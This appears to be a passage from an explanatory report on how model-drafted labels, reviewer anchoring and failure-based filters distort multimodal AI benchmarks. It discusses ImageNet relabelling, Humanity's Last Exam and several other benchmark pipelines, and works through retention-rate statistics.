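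Three of these four experiments used text, and none had people review finished questions about pictures, which is what most benchmark reviewers do. The bias could be weaker for pictures, since a reviewer can often check the answer by looking. It could be as strong or stronger when the answer depends on a small detail, a blurred sign or a few seconds of sound, because checking then takes much more effort than accepting the model's answer.

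### What assisted labels do to agreement and scores

Anchoring raises agreement between reviewers even if it doesn't improve their accuracy. Two reviewers who are each right on 80% of four-option questions and err independently agree on 65% of them. If both see a draft that is also 80% accurate, and each accepts it without thinking on an independently chosen random half of the items, they agree on 74%, although each is still right on only 80%. Kappa would also rise, and a team might report this as better quality.

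Anchoring also adds to the advantage that a drafting model and its relatives can have on the benchmark it drafted. Suppose a benchmark's gold labels are one of these reviewers' answers, and three models are tested on it, each right on 80% of items. One is the drafting model, one is a close relative that gives the same answer as the drafting model on 85% of items, and one is unrelated to both.

| Model (true accuracy 80%) | Score on unassisted labels | Score on assisted labels |
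|---|---|---|
| Drafting model | 65% | 83% |
| Close relative | 65% | 75% |
| Unrelated model | 65% | 65% |

Errors in the unassisted labels lower every model's score equally, so the ranking is fair. The assisted labels contain just as many errors, but half of the items are labelled with the drafting model's own answer, whether or not it is correct.

The figures from Schroeder and colleagues follow this pattern. They scored models with F1, which combines the share of a model's tags that the crowd also chose with the share of the crowd's tags that the model found. The models' answers stayed the same, but GPT-4's average F1 rose from 0.47 against the unassisted crowd to 0.79 against workers who had seen its suggestions. The average F1 of the open model Llama 3.1 70B rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

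They also scored Llama's tags against GPT-4's and got 0.62, compared with 0.44 against human tags. If workers had accepted everything GPT-4 suggested, Llama's score would have risen by 0.18, even though Llama had no part in making the benchmark, and GPT-4's score would have been perfect. Real workers don't accept everything, so the actual effect would be smaller.

Some of the rise in F1 may come from suggestions helping people find the right tags, rather than from anchoring. Scoring GPT-4 against the labels of workers who had seen only Llama's suggestions could show how much. GPT-4 should do about as well on those labels as on labels made with its own suggestions if the suggestions mainly helped, and clearly worse if anchoring was responsible. In their main comparison, Schroeder and colleagues score each model only against labels made with its own suggestions.

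One measure in the video study has a similar problem. Gutiérrez and colleagues used CLIP to calculate how tightly the frames in each segment cluster, and found that assisted segments were more coherent in 25 of the 30 clips. But a fine-tuned CLIP-style model had produced the suggestions, so the result partly measures how far volunteers had moved towards CLIP's way of dividing a video. The team presents it as evidence of standardisation, not of correctness.

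### The case for showing suggestions

Annotators working without help also make mistakes, and a model's predictions can reveal some of them. The best evidence on images comes from ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes whose original labels date from 2012. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled 31,250 of its validation images. Nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind, so the annotators saw 20 model predictions for each image. The team acknowledges that seeing these predictions may have biased the annotators.

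They then went back to 2,972 difficult images, whose new labels did not include the original one. For each image, annotators saw four sets of labels in random order and without names: GPT-4o's, the first-pass labels, the original ImageNet label and the prediction of SigLIP 2, an image–text model. GPT-4o had given a valid answer that disagreed with the first pass on about 1,500 of these images. The shares below follow from the totals that Kisel and colleagues published for the disputed images:

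| Annotators' decision | Images with one first-pass label | Images with several |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced the first-pass label with GPT-4o's answer | 34.1% | 5.7% |
| Combined the two | 18.5% | 43.8% |
| Kept first-pass labels without adding GPT-4o's | 30.9% | 47.5% |
| Chose something else | 16.5% | 3.0% |

The annotators confirmed or added GPT-4o's answer in about half of the disputed cases (52.6% and 49.5%). Where the first pass had given a single label, they judged it completely wrong 50.6% of the time on the second look. These annotators were trained and had already been trying to fix ImageNet's mistakes, but their own mistakes would have remained without the second look.

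No group reviewed the same images without suggestions, so some of the changes may come from anchoring. Removing the names at least kept annotators from trusting or distrusting an answer because it came from an AI, and they rejected GPT-4o's answers nearly as often as they accepted them. Still, GPT-4o's measured accuracy on the difficult images rose from 34% to 55% after a review in which people saw its answers. The scoring rule makes such a rise more likely because it counts a prediction as correct if it matches any of an image's labels, so adding a doubtful label can raise a model's score but never lower it.

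One result suggests that much of the gain is real. Before the annotators had reviewed GPT-4o's answers, its accuracy on all 31,250 images was already 6.0 points higher on the first-pass labels than on the original ones. EVA-02, a model trained directly on ImageNet's original labels, lost 0.1 points. Kisel and colleagues argue that the more a model has learned from the original labels, the less it gains when someone corrects them.

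*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on all 50,000 validation images, reports gains of 5 to 6 points for GPT-5.4, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4. The seven annotators had seen suggestions from two other image–text models, OWLv2 and OpenCLIP, which may share some of the newer models' mistakes. In a second phase, still under way at publication, annotators see optional, anonymous predictions from multimodal models instead.

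Volkov and colleagues argue that trained annotators working with such predictions give the best quality now possible at this scale, better than people or models alone. The argument rests largely on the review of difficult images, which had no independent answer key. They concede that the predictions "may still nudge" annotators, and warn that a benchmark labelled by the models it tests may measure how closely other models agree with the labelling model.

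### Which remedies have been tested?

| Remedy | Status | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Label first, reveal later | Tested against showing AI results at the start | X-rays |
| Blind control sample | Used in experiments, seldom in building benchmarks | Text, video |
| Planted errors | Tested as a way to measure missed errors | Company reports |
| Competing suggestions | Used, without a comparison group | Photographs |
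| Hiding that suggestions come from AI | Tested, with little difference | Text |
| Hiding the model's confidence | Only proposed | None |

The most direct remedy is to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the model's. The team can then count how often reviewers switched and check whether switching helped. *Who Goes First?* (2022) tested whether deciding first takes longer. In the study, 19 veterinary radiologists looked for findings in X-rays and saw an AI tool's results either at the start or after making a provisional decision. Deciding first did not lengthen the task.

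In a benchmark, the reviewer can do the equivalent by answering the question before seeing the gold label. Jang and Kim's extra test of *AQUA* worked this way, and on the more ambiguous questions it exposed disagreements that the two approving workers had not raised.

*WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) used the same order for a text dataset in eleven languages, in which annotators infer facts about a speaker, such as age group or diet, from a short text. Annotators labelled everything before anyone considered the model's output. A senior expert then reviewed some of the disagreements and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. There was no comparison group, so the effect of this order on the labels is unknown. The model could also have influenced the labels through the annotation guidelines, which GPT-4o helped to develop, though experts revised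 them.

A blind control sample is a random part of the data that people label without seeing any suggestions. It measures anchoring but doesn't prevent it, and the experiments above all had one for this reason. The sample has to be fairly large. If reviewers agree with the drafts on 80% of items when they can see them and on 70% when they can't, a team needs about 300 items in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a five-point gap would take about 1,100 in each condition. A team can also score models separately on the blind items to see whether the drafting model does better only on the assisted ones.

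In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether reviewers catch wrong suggestions. They showed 2,784 crowdworkers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a value "according to the AI", which the researchers had chosen themselves so that they could plant errors. Workers caught 82% of values with a simple slip such as swapped digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required applying the task's rules to detect.

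No reviewers read the tables without suggestions, so the 31% may reflect how hard the rules are as much as any influence from the AI's value. The difference between error types matters more to a benchmark team. If 100 drafts are wrong, half through slips and half through broken rules, reviewers would miss about 44 of them at these rates. A team that planted only slips would expect them to miss 18. Planted errors therefore need to resemble the drafting model's real mistakes. Beck, Eckman and colleagues modelled theirs on errors that a language model had made in earlier work.

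In the same experiment, a bonus for the most accurate 10% of workers made no difference. Whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong had no clear effect on how workers judged the next seven. Workers who had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion rejected fewer. They missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, and overall accuracy hardly changed. A team that mainly wants to avoid missed errors should probably let reviewers flag an item with one click and have someone else write the correction. Workers who were more sceptical of AI in an earlier survey caught more errors, but the researchers did not assign those views, so other differences between people may have contributed.

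Competing suggestions give reviewers a choice instead of a single answer to accept. The ImageNet team showed reviewers suggestions from its four anonymous sources, but never compared showing four suggestions with showing one. Competing suggestions, like agreement checks between models, work less well when the sources make the same mistakes.

Hiding that a suggestion came from AI appears to have little effect by itself. When Schroeder and colleagues told one group that its suggested tags came from AI and did not tell another, both groups adopted most of the tags and rated them about equally helpful.

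Showing reviewers the model's confidence scores could reduce bias or increase it. A low score may prompt a closer look, but a high one may persuade a reviewer not to check, which is a reason to hide it. Schroeder and colleagues suggest showing confidence scores or alternative answers to keep annotators from converging on the model's answer, but they tested neither. Annotators in the MILO trial saw scores and pre-selected labels together, so the trial can't isolate the effect of the scores.

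## What happens when items are kept because models fail them?

Models also influence a benchmark when a team uses their results on drafted items to decide which ones to keep. A blind run, like the one behind *MMGist*, drops items that a model gets right without the picture. It would drop a question about the colour of a ripe banana, because a model can guess "yellow". In a failure filter, the model sees the picture and the team keeps only the items it gets wrong. A question about the colour of a parked car would pass a blind run, but a failure filter would drop it because current models can answer it from the picture.

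A failure filter tests only whether the chosen models give the gold answer, so it can keep items that are hard as well as items whose gold answer is wrong. Unlike a blind run, it does not test whether an item needs its picture.

### Blind runs in MMStar, MMMU-Pro and LiveXiv

MMStar and MMMU-Pro, two benchmarks from 2024, both used blind runs, in which models answer the questions without seeing the pictures. MMStar pooled 22,401 items from older benchmarks and ran eight language models on them this way. Dropping the items that these models solved too often removed 48% and left 11,607. People then chose 1,000 of those by hand, which removed 91% of the remainder. MMStar also counted how many of 16 multimodal models solved each candidate with its picture, but it used the counts to mix easy and hard items, not to keep only the items that models failed.

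MMMU-Pro gave questions from the earlier MMMU benchmark to four language models ten times each, and dropped a question if at least three of the models usually got it right. Repeated tries matter because a model guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time, while three independent guesses are all right only 1.6% of the time. Models tend to repeat the same guess, so the real protection against lucky guesses is weaker. MMMU-Pro then sampled 1,800 of the remaining questions, and reviewers rejected 70 of them (3.9%) while adding answer options.

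*LiveXiv* (Shabtay, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) generates questions from new scientific papers without human involvement. GPT-4o writes questions about figures and tables, and Llama-3.1-70B, a text-only model, answers each one several times without the picture. Dropping the questions it consistently got right removed about 30% of them.

LiveXiv's second filter does almost the opposite of keeping questions that models fail. The pipeline gives Claude Sonnet the picture, the question and GPT-4o's answer, and drops the question if Claude disagrees. In a manual check of a subset, this step reduced the share of wrong answers by 38.5% and removed 6.15% of the valid questions. Some of those valid questions were probably too hard for Claude. Shabtay and colleagues used only one checking model, about as strong as GPT-4o, because they expected more checkers to remove too many difficult questions.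 The first version of the benchmark had 16,328 questions.

### Why failures collect wrong labels

A mislabelled item looks very hard because every model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. To find out how often this happens, Guo (2026) simulated failure filters in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, using images whose labels people had already rechecked.

The images were ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, and the main standard was the relabelling by Volkov, Kisel and colleagues. Guo counted an original label as wrong if the annotators had found no object of that class in the image. They were unsure about 2% of the images, which left 48,912, and 11.1% of those had a wrong label. Guo then ran 103 public classifiers, which are models that choose one class from a fixed list. Of these, 67 had learned from ImageNet's own labels, 22 were image–text models such as CLIP, and 14 had first trained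 on much larger collections. The table shows what happens as the filter becomes stricter:

| Rule for keeping an image | Share of images kept | Wrong labels among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 100% | 11.1% |
| One ResNet-50, a common classifier, fails | 23.5% | 27.6% |
| Four models all fail | 10.8% | 41.4% |
| CLIP fails on all 324 zoomed crops | 3.3% | 53.6% |
| All 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet labels fail | 3.8% | 61% |

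(The last row leaves out one of the 67 because it was still running when Guo did the main analysis.)

The 66 classifiers all missed 1,892 images, and the annotators reached a clear verdict on 1,833 of them. Of these, 61% had wrong labels. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, so a classifier could name one of the others and be marked wrong. Only 11% had a correct label and a single object that no classifier recognised, which is the kind of image a team hopes to find.

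Guo explains the increase with a short formula:

wrong share among survivors = wrong share in the pool × share of wrong items that survive ÷ share of all items that survive

Guo's totals are enough to fill in each term for the strictest filter:

| | Wrong label | Correct label | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 5,410 | 43,502 | 48,912 |
| Missed by all 66 classifiers | about 1,120 | about 710 | 1,833 |
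| Share that survives | 20.7% | 1.6% | 3.75% |

The formula gives 11.1% × 20.7% ÷ 3.75% = 61%, the share of surviving images that were mislabelled. About four in five mislabelled images were removed because at least one classifier predicted the same wrong label, but a mislabelled image was still about 13 times as likely to survive as a correctly labelled one.

The formula also gives an upper limit on how much a filter can raise the share of wrong items. At worst, every wrong item survives, and the original share is divided by the fraction of items kept. LiveXiv's blind run kept 70% of the questions, so it raised the share by a factor of 1.4 at most. MMStar's kept 52%, for a maximum factor of 1.9. A failure filter that keeps 5% could raise the share twentyfold, capped at 100%.

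Guo found that the strictest filter worked much like a tool for detecting label errors. Among the same number of images with the lowest average classifier confidence in their labels, 58% were mislabelled, and the filter had also kept 77% of them. People who look for mislabelled data use such rankings to decide what to fix or throw out, while a failure filter keeps many of the same images for a benchmark.

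One weakness of the study is that the labels it used as its standard were also made with help from models. Volkov's annotators saw model suggestions, and in the older relabelling that Guo used as a second check, people accepted or rejected classes that models had proposed. If the suggestions anchored the annotators, they may have called labels wrong too readily on the images that models missed. The older relabelling gives an even higher figure, 69%, but it would share this bias. CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, provides evidence from people working without model suggestions, with about 50 people voting on each image. Only 0.8% of its labels disagree with the most common vote, yet about half of the images that survived the strictest filters had wrong labels. The numbers are small, 7 out of 13 in one case, but they also show a higher rate of wrong labels among the images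 that were kept.

### Where the pattern holds and where it breaks

The share of images that a filter keeps predicts most of the increase. Guo fitted a curve to 462 filters built from the first group of classifiers, and it works out to roughly

wrong share among survivors = 1.3 × wrong share in the pool ÷ (share kept)^0.47

Each time the share of items kept halves, the share of wrong labels among them rises by a factor of about 1.4. If 5% of a pool's labels are wrong and a filter keeps a tenth of the items, the curve predicts that 19% of the kept items have wrong labels. A slightly more detailed version, with a separate fit for each way of making a filter stricter, was off by 2.4 percentage points on average when Guo applied it to filters made from the other two groups of classifiers. It predicted 41.5% for the four-model rule from the ImageNet-D benchmark, and the measured share was 41.4%.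 For the CLIP rule from the ImageNet-Hard benchmark, it predicted 47.3%, and the measured share was 53.6%.

The test closest to a multimodal benchmark used VQA v2, a large set of questions about photographs with ten human answers each. The official answer is the most common one. Guo called it disputed if fewer than half of the ten people gave it, and 19% of a sample of 50,000 questions had a disputed answer. Six vision–language models then answered the questions. Typically, 44% of the questions that one model failed had disputed answers, as did 59% of those that three models failed and 66% of those that all six failed. Keeping only the questions that all six failed left 13.4% of the sample. By the formula, this filter kept nearly half of all disputed questions and about 6% of the others. The ImageNet curve predicted the results for 27 such filters to within 1.6 points on average.

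A disputed answer isn't necessarily wrong. One of the surviving questions asks why an animal's stripe looks the way it does. Its official answer is "photoshop", which one person in ten gave, while others answered "heredity", "painted" and "birth defect". Guo's main test gave credit only for the official answer. Under the dataset's own more lenient rule, which accepts any answer that at least three people gave, the curve's average error grew to 7.9 points. For the strictest filter, the curve predicted 67%, but the measured share was 77%.

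The pattern does not hold in four other cases. ImageNet-A, a set of hard photographs, came from a filter that let a classifier choose among only 200 of the 1,000 classes. When Guo repeated a version of that rule, it kept 2.3% of the images, and the curve predicted that 60.4% of them would have wrong labels, but the measured share was 24.1%. With all 1,000 classes available, the same rule kept 6.9% of the images, and 28% of them had wrong labels, within 4 points of the prediction. With fewer classes to choose from, the classifier disagrees with fewer labels, right or wrong, so the filter keeps fewer images without raising the share that are mislabelled.

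On CIFAR-10, the curve underestimated the share of wrong labels under the strictest filters, probably because the best classifiers rarely miss a correctly labelled image, so most of the images they do miss are mislabelled. The best one misclassified 0.8% of the test set. The curve was also too low on ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of photographs gathered in the same way as ImageNet. It predicted that 46% of the images missed by all 66 classifiers would have wrong labels, but 67% did.

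These two cases matter for current benchmarks because models keep improving. In Guo's data, wrong labels accounted for 18% of the mistakes made by the 2012 model AlexNet and 42% of those made by the most accurate of the 66 classifiers. A team that filters with today's best models should expect a larger share of its "hard" items to be faulty than a team that used the same rule a few years ago.

The last exception, AdVQA, is a good sign for benchmark builders. People wrote its questions to fool a model, so Guo expected a larger share of disputed answers than in VQA v2, but the share was smaller, 10.5% against 19.2%. This may be because AdVQA's team asked at least two further annotators whether each question was valid and dropped questions that failed this check, although Guo proposed this explanation only after seeing the result.

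### The models used as filters lose out

Keeping only the items that a model fails also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose two models each answer 700 of 1,000 items correctly. Both are right on 600 items, each is the only one right on another 100, and both are wrong on 200. If a team keeps only the items the first model fails, 300 remain, the 200 that both got wrong and the 100 that only the second got right. The first model now scores 0% and the second 33%, although they scored the same on the full set.

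Real filter models usually score a little above zero, because they don't give the same answer every time. But filtering can still lower their ranking sharply. ImageNet-Hard kept images that one version of CLIP had misclassified, and in Guo's test that version came last of 103 classifiers. The filter put it behind AlexNet, even though it classifies 75.5% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly and AlexNet only 56.5%. Correcting the labels as far as possible raised it only to 98th. ResNet-50 likewise came last on a sample from ImageNet-A, which was filtered with ResNet-50 models.

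Filtering with one model may also lower the scores of related models. On the half of ImageNet-Hard that comes from ImageNet, the 22 image–text models scored on average 12.5 points below what their accuracy on ordinary images would predict. Correcting the labels reduced the shortfall to 8.4 points. Guo suggests that filtering with CLIP may have collected the wrong labels that lower such models' scores the most, but has not tested this.

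An agreement check like LiveXiv's could instead favour the model that does the checking, because that model decides which questions have acceptable answers. Claude Sonnet, the checker, scored 75.4% on LiveXiv's questions about figures and 83.5% on those about tables, while the runner-up, Qwen2-VL, scored 66.6% and 62.1%. Shabtay and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may favour Claude. They also built a version in which Claude wrote the questions and GPT-4o checked them, and the ranking stayed the same. This is evidence against an advantage specific to checking, but Claude had a part in both versions, so it could have gained from either role. GPT-4o, which wrote the questions for the first version, scored only 60.3% and 54.5%, so writing them gave it no obvious help.

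Blind runs could have a milder effect of the same kind. A Llama blind run removes the questions that Llama can answer from the text alone, so a multimodal model built on Llama might lose more questions it would have answered correctly than its rivals would. None of these studies measured this effect.

### What review after filtering can repair

When items are kept because models fail them, reviewers start with a pool that has a much larger share of faulty items. The single reviewer in the earlier worked example misses a fifth of the faulty items and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. If 11% of the pool is faulty, about 2.6% of the resulting benchmark would be faulty. If 61% is faulty, as among the images that all 66 classifiers missed, the same error rates would leave a benchmark that is about 25% faulty. A second independent reviewer who must also accept each item would reduce that to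 6% or 7%, provided the two don't overlook the same faults.

The published benchmarks support this. The ImageNet-Hard team removed 2,280 images with debatable labels after filtering and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were still doubtful. Guo matched 5,464 ImageNet-Hard images to the relabelled ImageNet originals and found that the benchmark accepts no correct answer for 32% of them. The two figures come from different methods, but the gap suggests that the clean-up missed many wrong labels.

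ImageNet-A seems to be labelled more accurately than ImageNet-Hard. After its filter, annotators selected photographs that clearly showed a single object. One volunteer relabelled a sample of 200 for Guo without seeing any model's output, and 10% of the labels the volunteer could judge were wrong, about the same as in ImageNet as a whole. The volunteer couldn't decide on 60 of the 200, so the share of wrong labels in the sample could be anywhere from 7% to 37%. If the difference is real, one reason may be that ImageNet-A's annotators kept an image only if they had a reason to, whereas ImageNet-Hard's team looked for reasons to remove one.

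Items that pass verification can still be hard for models. Guo took the 5,735 ImageNet images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers missed and kept only the 444 that both relabellings confirmed as showing the labelled object and nothing else from the class list. The 36 classifiers not used for filtering averaged 22% accuracy on the larger set and 44% on the verified one, compared with 79% on all of ImageNet. About half of their errors on the larger set came from wrong labels. Such strict verification discards most images, however, including all but 41 of the 1,892 that every classifier missed.

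Reviewing the kept items can't bring back those the filter discarded, and it does little to correct the filter models' scores. Even if all 200 items that both models failed in the example above have perfect labels, both models would still score zero on them.

### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known benchmark to combine a failure filter with expert review. It consists of very hard academic questions collected from specialists. Contributors could submit a short-answer question only if several leading models failed to answer it, and a multiple-choice question only if the models did worse on average than random guessing.

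The system logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 of them (19%) produced a question the models could not answer. Reviewers with graduate degrees then gave each question one to three reviews, mainly to help its author make it clearer and more precise. In a second round, the organisers and trained reviewers approved the best questions. The public benchmark has 2,500 questions, or 19% of those that reached the reviewers. Only about 350 of these (14%) need a picture as well as text, so the benchmark is mostly a test of text models.

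One question could account for several attempts. When models reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged contributors to change details such as the number of options. This improves some questions, but revising a question until the models fail also gives badly worded versions more chances to get through. The $500,000 prize pool paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Contributors had no reason to submit wrong answers on purpose, but they could win money only if the models failed their questions, and models almost always fail a question whose answer key is mistaken.

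If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong answer key and nearly all of those passed the filter, the formula gives about 3,500 questions with wrong answers among the 13,000 sent to reviewers, or 27%. A question with a wrong key would usually pass because a model would have to make the same mistake to be scored as correct. The real share of wrong keys before the filter is unknown, so nobody can say how many of the benchmark's errors the filter caused.

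Phan and colleagues held a public review period after release to correct errors, and outside auditors went on to report ambiguous questions and wrong answers. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, then rechecked all 2,500 questions. Subject experts judged each question, answer and explanation, several models tried the question eight times, and a second group of experts made the final decision. Where a question was faulty but fixable, two expert teams proposed corrections independently. The outcome was:

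| Result of the recheck | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted without changes | 668 | 26.7% |
| Corrected and accepted | 1,143 | 45.7% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 27.6% |

Many of the 1,143 corrections changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect scores, so they don't all mean the gold answer was wrong. The change in scores gives a rough estimate of how many text-only questions had the question or the answer corrected. GPT-5.2 gained 10.0 points on the text-only questions, from 33.4% to 43.3%, and 38.0 points on the ones where the correction had changed the question or the answer. If its scores on the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones must be about 10.0 ÷ 38.0 = 26% of the total. The same calculation for the other six models gives between 24% and 29%. So about a quarter of the text-only questions probably had a fault in the question or the answer that Zhai and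 colleagues thought worth fixing.

One corrected question was about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects each piece. It asked how often the second model accepts the draft if both are the same model. The original answer was "less than 1", because small numerical differences can arise between computations. The theoretical answer is exactly 1, so a model that applied the algorithm correctly would have been marked wrong.

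The corrected scores warrant some caution because the models' own answers were part of the evidence for the corrections. A correction that moves an answer towards what models usually give raises scores whether or not it is right. The team also works at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models in the comparison. Experts made the final decisions, which is a safeguard, but they had seen the models' answers, which could have anchored their judgement.

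### Humanity's First Exam

A benchmark with a deliberately similar name, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), uses a much milder filter. Its questions are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming.

| | Humanity's Last Exam | Humanity's First Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 2,500 | 544, in 136 groups of four |
| Share with pictures | about 14% | 58% |
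| Filter | Models must fail, or do worse than guessing | One model must fail at least once in four tries |
| Main check by people | Experts refine and approve questions | Four people solve the first question of each group, then the team audits the group |
| Best score at release for a model that reads images | 8.0% (o1) | 97.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

Five models tried each first question four times, and one error in the 20 tries was enough to keep the question. If all five models get a question right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A filter like this therefore keeps many questions that models nearly always solve. A filter that keeps 64% of a pool can raise the share of wrong answers by a factor of at most 1.6.

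The human checks were much stricter than the model filter. The team wrote four variants of each of 321 initial questions, which at least one of seven models had to get wrong. They abandoned six questions for lack of suitable variants. Four people who had not worked on a question then tried to solve it without a calculator or other tools, and the team dropped the 64 questions that fewer than three of them got right. This is a good way to catch wrong gold labels, because a wrong label survives only if at least three people independently make the same mistake. It also avoids anchoring, since the solvers don't see the gold label first.

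An audit of the remaining 251 groups removed another 115 (46%) because of ambiguity, wrong answer keys, grading problems or variants that tested something different. This is hard to reconcile with an earlier review of the 248 wrong answers that people gave, in which the reviewer blamed the person in 244 cases and the question in only four. Either most of the faults were in the variants, which nobody had been asked to solve, or the reviewer was too quick to blame people.

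The models used in the filter did not obviously score much lower as a result. GPT-5.5, one of the original five, got 84.5% on a single try, and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, got 87.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 60.0% and the newer Sonnet 5 got 66.6%. These gaps can't show whether the filter lowered scores, because newer models would be expected to do somewhat better anyway. Of the 18 models in the main ranking, 16 came out after the team had finished writing questions.

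The variants remain the weakest part of the validation. They make up 408 of the 544 questions, but the human test covered only the first question in each group. Claude Fable 5.2 later checked one failed response for each question and model with a wrong answer, and flagged only about 3% of the wrong answers as possibly correct. That is reassuring, but Claude could share the other models' mistakes. In one spatial reasoning group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. It drew 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, compared with 11 wrong answers in total for the other three questions. Kelly and colleagues note that the group had passed their manual audit. Given what Guo found about images that nearly every model gets wrong, it would still be worth having four people solve that variant.

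## What does a retention rate tell you?

Benchmark papers often cite the share of items kept after filtering and review as a sign of quality. But a low share does not by itself show that the reviewers were strict, nor does a high one show that the drafts were good.

Stage retention is the share of items entering a stage that pass it. End-to-end retention is the share of items in the candidate pool that reach the finished benchmark. For *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, annotators wrote 3,466 items. Of these, 1,164 (33.6%) passed the first round of review, 559 of those (48.0%) passed the second, and 522 of those (93.4%) passed the third. Multiplying the three rates gives the end-to-end retention, 15.1%.

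### Why teams drop items

Teams drop items because the items are faulty, because models find them too easy, or because the benchmark already has enough of that kind. Each reason has a different effect on the label error rate. Suppose a pool of 1,000 items has 100 wrong gold labels, and a team drops 300 items:

- Reviewers looking for faults might catch 80 of the wrong labels and also reject 220 sound items. The 700 left include 20 wrong labels, or 2.9%.
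- A filter that drops items models answer correctly removes almost no wrong labels. The 700 left still include about 100 of them, or 14%.
- A team that simply has too many items and drops 300 at random leaves about 70 wrong labels, or 10%.

Retention is 70% in every case, but the error rate falls, rises or stays the same.

Reviewers sometimes reject items whose labels are correct. For *LG-Bench* (2026), a life-sciences benchmark, a committee of models cut 13,250 generated questions to 10,597, and human experts then rejected another 397. Of those, 214 (54%) were technically correct but asked about trivial details. Reviewers of *Humanity's Sixth Sense* dropped two-thirds of the items in the first round, mostly because the answer was plainly visible in the picture or was a matter of opinion. The benchmark is meant to test inference, so the items with visible answers were unsuitable even though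 the answers weren't wrong.

### Five published funnels

*ChineseSimpleVQA* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has two factual questions in Chinese about each of its pictures, which come from Wikipedia. For *DisasterVQA* (Al-Mohannadi, Firoz and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o drafted nine questions about each of 1,395 photographs, nearly all of disasters. DRPixelBench, which Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *DR Pixel*, contains questions that a model must answer by searching a million pages of scientific papers. The table lists these three alongside *Humanity's Sixth Sense* and Waste-Bench, Ali and Khan's questions about cluttered waste.

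| Benchmark | Stage | Entered | Left | Retention | What the stage mainly removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Humanity's Sixth Sense* | First review | 3,466 | 1,164 | 33.6% | Answers visible in the picture, no consensus |
| | Second review | 1,164 | 559 | 48.0% | Same rules |
| | Third review | 559 | 522 | 93.4% | Same rules |
| ChineseSimpleVQA | Difficulty filter | 10,018 | 6,116 | 61.0% | Questions that four models all got right |
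| | Human review | 6,116 | 4,822 | 78.8% | Questions that annotators could not repair |
| | Expert selection | 4,822 | 2,200 | 45.6% | Surplus questions |
| DisasterVQA | Two rounds of human review | 12,555 | 4,405 | 35.1% | Trivial, wrong or irrelevant questions |
| Waste-Bench | Human review | 11,424 | 9,520 | 83.3% | Irrelevant, unanswerable or repeated questions |
| DRPixelBench | 14 automatic filters | 100% | 2.33% | 2.3% | Off-target and guessable questions |
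| | Human review | 1,036 | 500 | 48.3% | Wrong, badly supported or open-ended answers |

The totals can't be compared directly, partly because the teams start counting at different points. Gu and colleagues' count of 10,018 questions begins after automatic checks. They collected 6,546 pictures and kept 1,100, an end-to-end retention of 16.8%, compared with 22.0% by the question counts in the table. The retention rate at their last stage also doesn't measure faults, because experts were choosing from questions that had already passed.

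In *DisasterVQA*, the first pair of reviewers corrected wrong answers and added new questions to fill gaps, but the paper doesn't report how many they added. The 35.1% is therefore the size of the finished set divided by the number of drafts, and the share of GPT-4o's drafts that survived must be lower. The rate also differs nearly fourfold between question types. GPT-4o drafted 4,185 questions of each type, and the finished set has 2,153 yes/no, 1,693 multiple-choice and 559 open-ended questions.

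The 83.3% retention rate in Waste-Bench may reflect a quota as much as the quality of the drafts. The benchmark has 952 pictures, and the totals work out to exactly 12 questions per picture before review and exactly 10 after. Reviewers who judged each question on its merits would be unlikely to end up with such a round number, so Ali and Khan may have aimed for ten per picture. The paper also gives the number removed as both 1,904 and 1,920, and the number kept as both 9,520 and 9,552.

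People scored 93.1% on *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, which kept 15% of its items, and 81.2% on Waste-Bench, which kept 83%. Their error rate was nearly three times as high on Waste-Bench, so wrong labels could be nearly three times as common there. But the gap doesn't prove that Waste-Bench has more wrong labels, because deformed objects in a heap of rubbish are hard to make out.

Sometimes the unit being counted changes between stages. *OmniVCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) started from 1,525,179 records of figures in scientific papers, and a keyword filter kept 98,632. The next count is 7,923 questions, and one record can produce several. Li, Li and colleagues explicitly decline to treat records and questions as interchangeable, so there is no end-to-end retention rate.

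### One funnel, filter by filter

Hu and colleagues publish the share of drafts left after each automatic filter on DRPixelBench. The last column here is the stage retention that follows from their figures:

| Filter, in order | Drafts left | Stage retention |
|---|---|---|
| Five checks of wording and answer format | 85.43% | 85% |
| A reader of the abstract might plausibly ask the question | 26.79% | 31% |
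| The wording reads naturally | 24.79% | 93% |
| A model given the evidence answers correctly | 22.06% | 89% |
| The answer still addresses the reader's original concern | 21.90% | 99% |
| A model can't answer from memory | 14.91% | 68% |
| General assumptions about machine learning don't give the answer away | 3.35% | 22% |
| A short web search doesn't find the answer | 3.35% | 100% |
| Two checks on whether the question needs a figure or table | 2.33% | 70% |

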